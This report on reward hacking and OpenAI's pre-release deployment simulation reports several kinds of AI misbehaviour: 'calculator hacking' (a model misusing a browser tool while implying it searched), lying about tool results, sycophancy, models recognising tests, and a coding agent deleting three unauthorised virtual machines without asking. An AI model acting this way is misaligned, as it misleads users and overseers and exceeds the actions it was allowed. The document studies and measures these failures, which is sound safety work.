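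Preference rewards have also distorted the output of image generators. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the reward score kept rising while the pictures became over-saturated. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that added people to pictures without being asked, because the reward model tended to score pictures of people higher.

Combining rewards helps only if at least one of them can detect the fault. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found distorted objects and duplicated limbs with every reward it tried, including a combination of a preference score and an object detector. It then tested eight existing reward models on pairs of pictures, one clean and one visibly faulty. The models preferred the clean picture between 39% and 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A new reward built from about 200 examples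 reached 80%. Adding it to training on the preference score raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

### The case for user ratings

Developers should still consider what users like. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and expert testers cannot anticipate what hundreds of millions of people need.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, provide good evidence that ratings help when other signals restrain them. The researchers, most of whom work at Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote, trained FLUX.2 with different rewards. A Gemini model compared the resulting pictures with the original model's:

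| Rewards used in training | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Checklist of what the prompt requested | 36.6% |
| Preference score | 50.7% |
| Both | 58.9% |
| Both, plus a check for unwanted additions when the prompt is strict | 64.2% |

Training on the preference score alone made the generator follow prompts less well than the original, and this worsened as training continued. The researchers explain that attractive pictures could earn enough reward to make up for missing objects. Training on the checklist alone was worse still, so the human preferences added something the checklist lacked. With the full set of rewards, increasing the number of votes used to train the reward model from 10,000 to about 5.6 million raised the win rate from 53.7% to 64.2%.

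Ban and colleagues also tried to stop the generator from using known tricks, such as filling pictures with meaningless text. Rewarding it for avoiding them gave a win rate of 52.6%. Cancelling any positive preference reward when a detector found a trick gave 63.5%, probably because this "veto" did not add another score for the generator to maximise. But the veto did no better overall than leaving the detectors out. Averaging the models trained with and without the veto gave a win rate of 66.0%. In blind public votes, the combined model rated 69 points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

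In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy in text models. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, measuring whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions or protected users' self-image when giving advice. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

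Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training examples may therefore be more to blame than users' preferences. They add that developers tend to benefit when sycophancy keeps people engaged, while users bear most of the harm.

This corrects the idea that sycophancy begins with ratings, but it does not rule out the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers did not train them on live ratings from a product like ChatGPT. A model can also learn sycophancy from examples and then become much more sycophantic when a later update weakens whatever restrained it, which is close to OpenAI's account.

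Ratings are good evidence of how people feel about an answer when they read it. A company would have to ask users again weeks or months later to learn whether the advice helped. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it might already have replaced the model that gave the advice by the time users replied.

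## Replaying real conversations before release

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for estimating, before a release, how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Adversarial prompts cannot show this rate. In the method, called deployment simulation, the unreleased model answers messages from recent conversations with the current model, and software counts the bad answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) test it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

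### How the method works

1. The developer draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, so that each kind of request appears about as often as in real use.
2. Software removes account details and other identifying information.
3. The developer keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes everything after it.
4. The unreleased model writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
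5. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The developer then fixes the instructions for a grader model, which counts the new kinds and the known ones.
6. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two sets of rates.

The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour is a simple share, and the error factor shows how far it was from the rate after release:

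forecast rate = flagged answers ÷ replayed answers

error factor = larger of the forecast and actual rates ÷ smaller of the two

A forecast of 10 per 100,000 answers has an error factor of 2 whether the actual rate is 5 or 20. The researchers add half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

The same graders judge both the replayed and the real answers, and they make mistakes. The comparison therefore tests how well a replay predicts the rate at which graders flag answers, which can differ from the true rate of misbehaviour.

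### Predicting the direction of change

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers forecast the behaviour of each of the three later models from its predecessor's conversations. They tracked 20 categories, 11 for harmful content, such as hate, and 9 for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

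They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. That test covers nine of the categories, which gave 27 cases where both methods could predict whether a rate would rise or fall:

| Actual change in the rate | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
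| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Neither method did much better than guessing on small changes. Large changes matter more for a release decision. The two methods disagreed on five of them, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five were about extremism, where every model had passed all the difficult prompts, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction.

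The other two disagreements were about help with violent crimes. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers. The simulation correctly predicted a fall. A set of old failures covers only a few situations, and a new model can do worse in those while doing better elsewhere.

The simulation was wrong about only one large change. It predicted that the rate of sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

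### The hypothesis that failed

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the forecasts, with some errors roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2 actual | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual | Error factor |
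|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But the simulation did not predict the rise in emotional reliance, which became two and a half times as common.

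Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that every rate stays the same. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were right:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real answers checked and K the number flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the success on lying about tools.

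Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the assumption of no change, and that their simulation has a fairly constant bias. The simulation had a smaller error than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know in advance which categories will change, so this advantage is less useful before a release than it looks afterwards.

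The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, and GPT-5.2's rates have one of about 0.87.

The registration was also imperfect. The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation, when nobody on the team had yet seen the results. After seeing them, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and correcting both made the simulation look worse. It still predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this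 result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. A user who asked for 17% of 2,340 might get the right number but wrongly believe the model had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Williams and colleagues do not say which part of the training rewarded it.

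OpenAI later had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations and ran its automated audit on the results. The audit found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem by running this test before release. GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour in reply to ordinary messages, so the old conversations did not need to contain it.

This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about. The same audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers, but this assumes the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

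Forecasting the habit's rate in GPT-5.4 went badly. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, well below GPT-5.2's 11.0, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ self-replay) × (self-replay ÷ actual)

The first part shows the effect of using older conversations, because the model and the test conditions stay the same. The second shows the effect of the test conditions, because the model and the kind of conversation stay the same.

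Most of the error for calculator hacking came from differences between the test conditions and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error factor in any category would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the test ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it involves misusing a tool.

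Using older conversations caused smaller errors, which more recent ones might reduce further. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions during those periods.

### Why rare failures need huge samples

A replay can measure only what appears in the sample. The table shows what to expect from 200,000 conversations, the number that the study drew from each of the three earlier models. The last column gives the sample that would produce about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% either way:

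| True rate | Expected cases in 200,000 | Chance of at least one | Sample for about 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | Nearly 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 86% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 2% | 1 billion |

The forecast for extremism in GPT-5.4 was probably based on two flagged answers. Two cases in 200,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000, so a forecast made from them cannot be precise.

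OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Much rarer failures still matter at its scale, so OpenAI presents deployment simulation as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a failure is likely and then correcting for the skewed sample. Suppose almost all failures of one kind occur in 1% of conversations. The developer could replay only those, finding about 100 times as many cases with the same amount of computing, and then divide the measured rate by 100 to estimate the overall rate. But the developer has to know which 1% to choose, so this helps less with failures nobody has thought of.

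Wrong flags by the grader also distort the estimates most when failures are rare, just as they lower a filter's precision.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was real or a test, and two monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The last column covers six other groups of tests, including coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming.

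| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The other tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A replayed conversation has few such clues because a real person wrote the messages. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

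These results are strong evidence that real contexts reduce evaluation awareness, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues answers that another model wrote, and it might notice the difference. OpenAI also notes that many of its existing tests use real messages, so replays have less of an advantage over those tests.

### Replaying work that involves tools

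An agent that edits code may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools and return a plausible result when the agent asks to open a file or run a command.

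The simulator can see what happened in the original task, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, look up results from similar requests, and read from network services without changing anything.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, GPT-5.4, over eight rounds. In later tests with a newer judge and newer agents, the figure was 42% to 43%, so the simulations were still fairly realistic, but the judge did better than guessing.

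### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI has used the method for several releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would produce forbidden content at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5. It forecast that sexual content would rise 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI's statistical test for these changes was lenient enough that testing ten categories would produce about one false alarm on average if nothing had changed.

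The replays of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. An earlier simulation had underestimated this behaviour 21-fold, so its absence is reassuring only if OpenAI's fixes to the simulation worked. To check them, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. The median error factor was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and chance could not explain some of the errors for misaligned behaviour.

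OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. This weakens the method's main appeal, which is that readers can later check whether a published forecast was right. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible.

The July forecast for coding agents did get a rough check against real use inside OpenAI. The simulation had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and monitoring found an increase of similar size. In one real case, the model could not find the three virtual machines a user had authorised it to delete, so it wiped three others without asking.

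In September OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 coding tasks. Monitors flagged 34 actions of this severity, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the mix of models in the original work. So the low awareness in replayed chats may not carry over to newer models and simulated tools.

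Excluding tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested made little difference, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Astra's reasoning was also less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Because the monitors rely on that reasoning, some of the improvement could come from weaker detection.

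### Outside testing with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

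Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat would also have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to real use. The forecasts were much worse for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error factor for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chain of thought matters more when a grader has to judge intent, for example whether a model deliberately presented an uncertain claim as fact.

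Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of these 11 were almost identical. Everyday faults may predict serious ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults too. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

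The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other models trained on similar policies. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI, so the agreement does not rule out this bias. Outside groups could repeat the comparison with judges from several companies, since the prompts are public.

### Conversations the replays leave out

For privacy, the ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it published only totals. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and developers' API requests. People may discuss more sensitive matters in temporary chats, so the forecasts could be less accurate for those subjects.

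A replay also stops after one answer, so it cannot show how a user would respond. Williams and colleagues report that early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. None of the 20 categories covers flattery, the fault in the April 2025 update, so a replay would have exposed it only if the audit for new behaviour had detected it.

The study excluded every conversation with a file attachment, because OpenAI's software could not yet process attachments. The ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 also left out conversations that combine text with other media. The results therefore do not show that deployment simulation works for uploaded images or audio. OpenAI has tested GPT-Live on real recordings, but it chose difficult ones, so the scores do not forecast how often failures occur.

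Using the method on image generators would raise new problems. Software can replace a name in a text message without changing the request much, but hiding the face in an uploaded photograph could remove what makes an edit harmful. Developers also cannot learn from old requests how people will use a feature that does not exist yet. A replay of Grok's traffic from early December 2025 would have contained no requests made with the "Edit Image" button, and far fewer of the public requests to undress people that followed Musk's posts.
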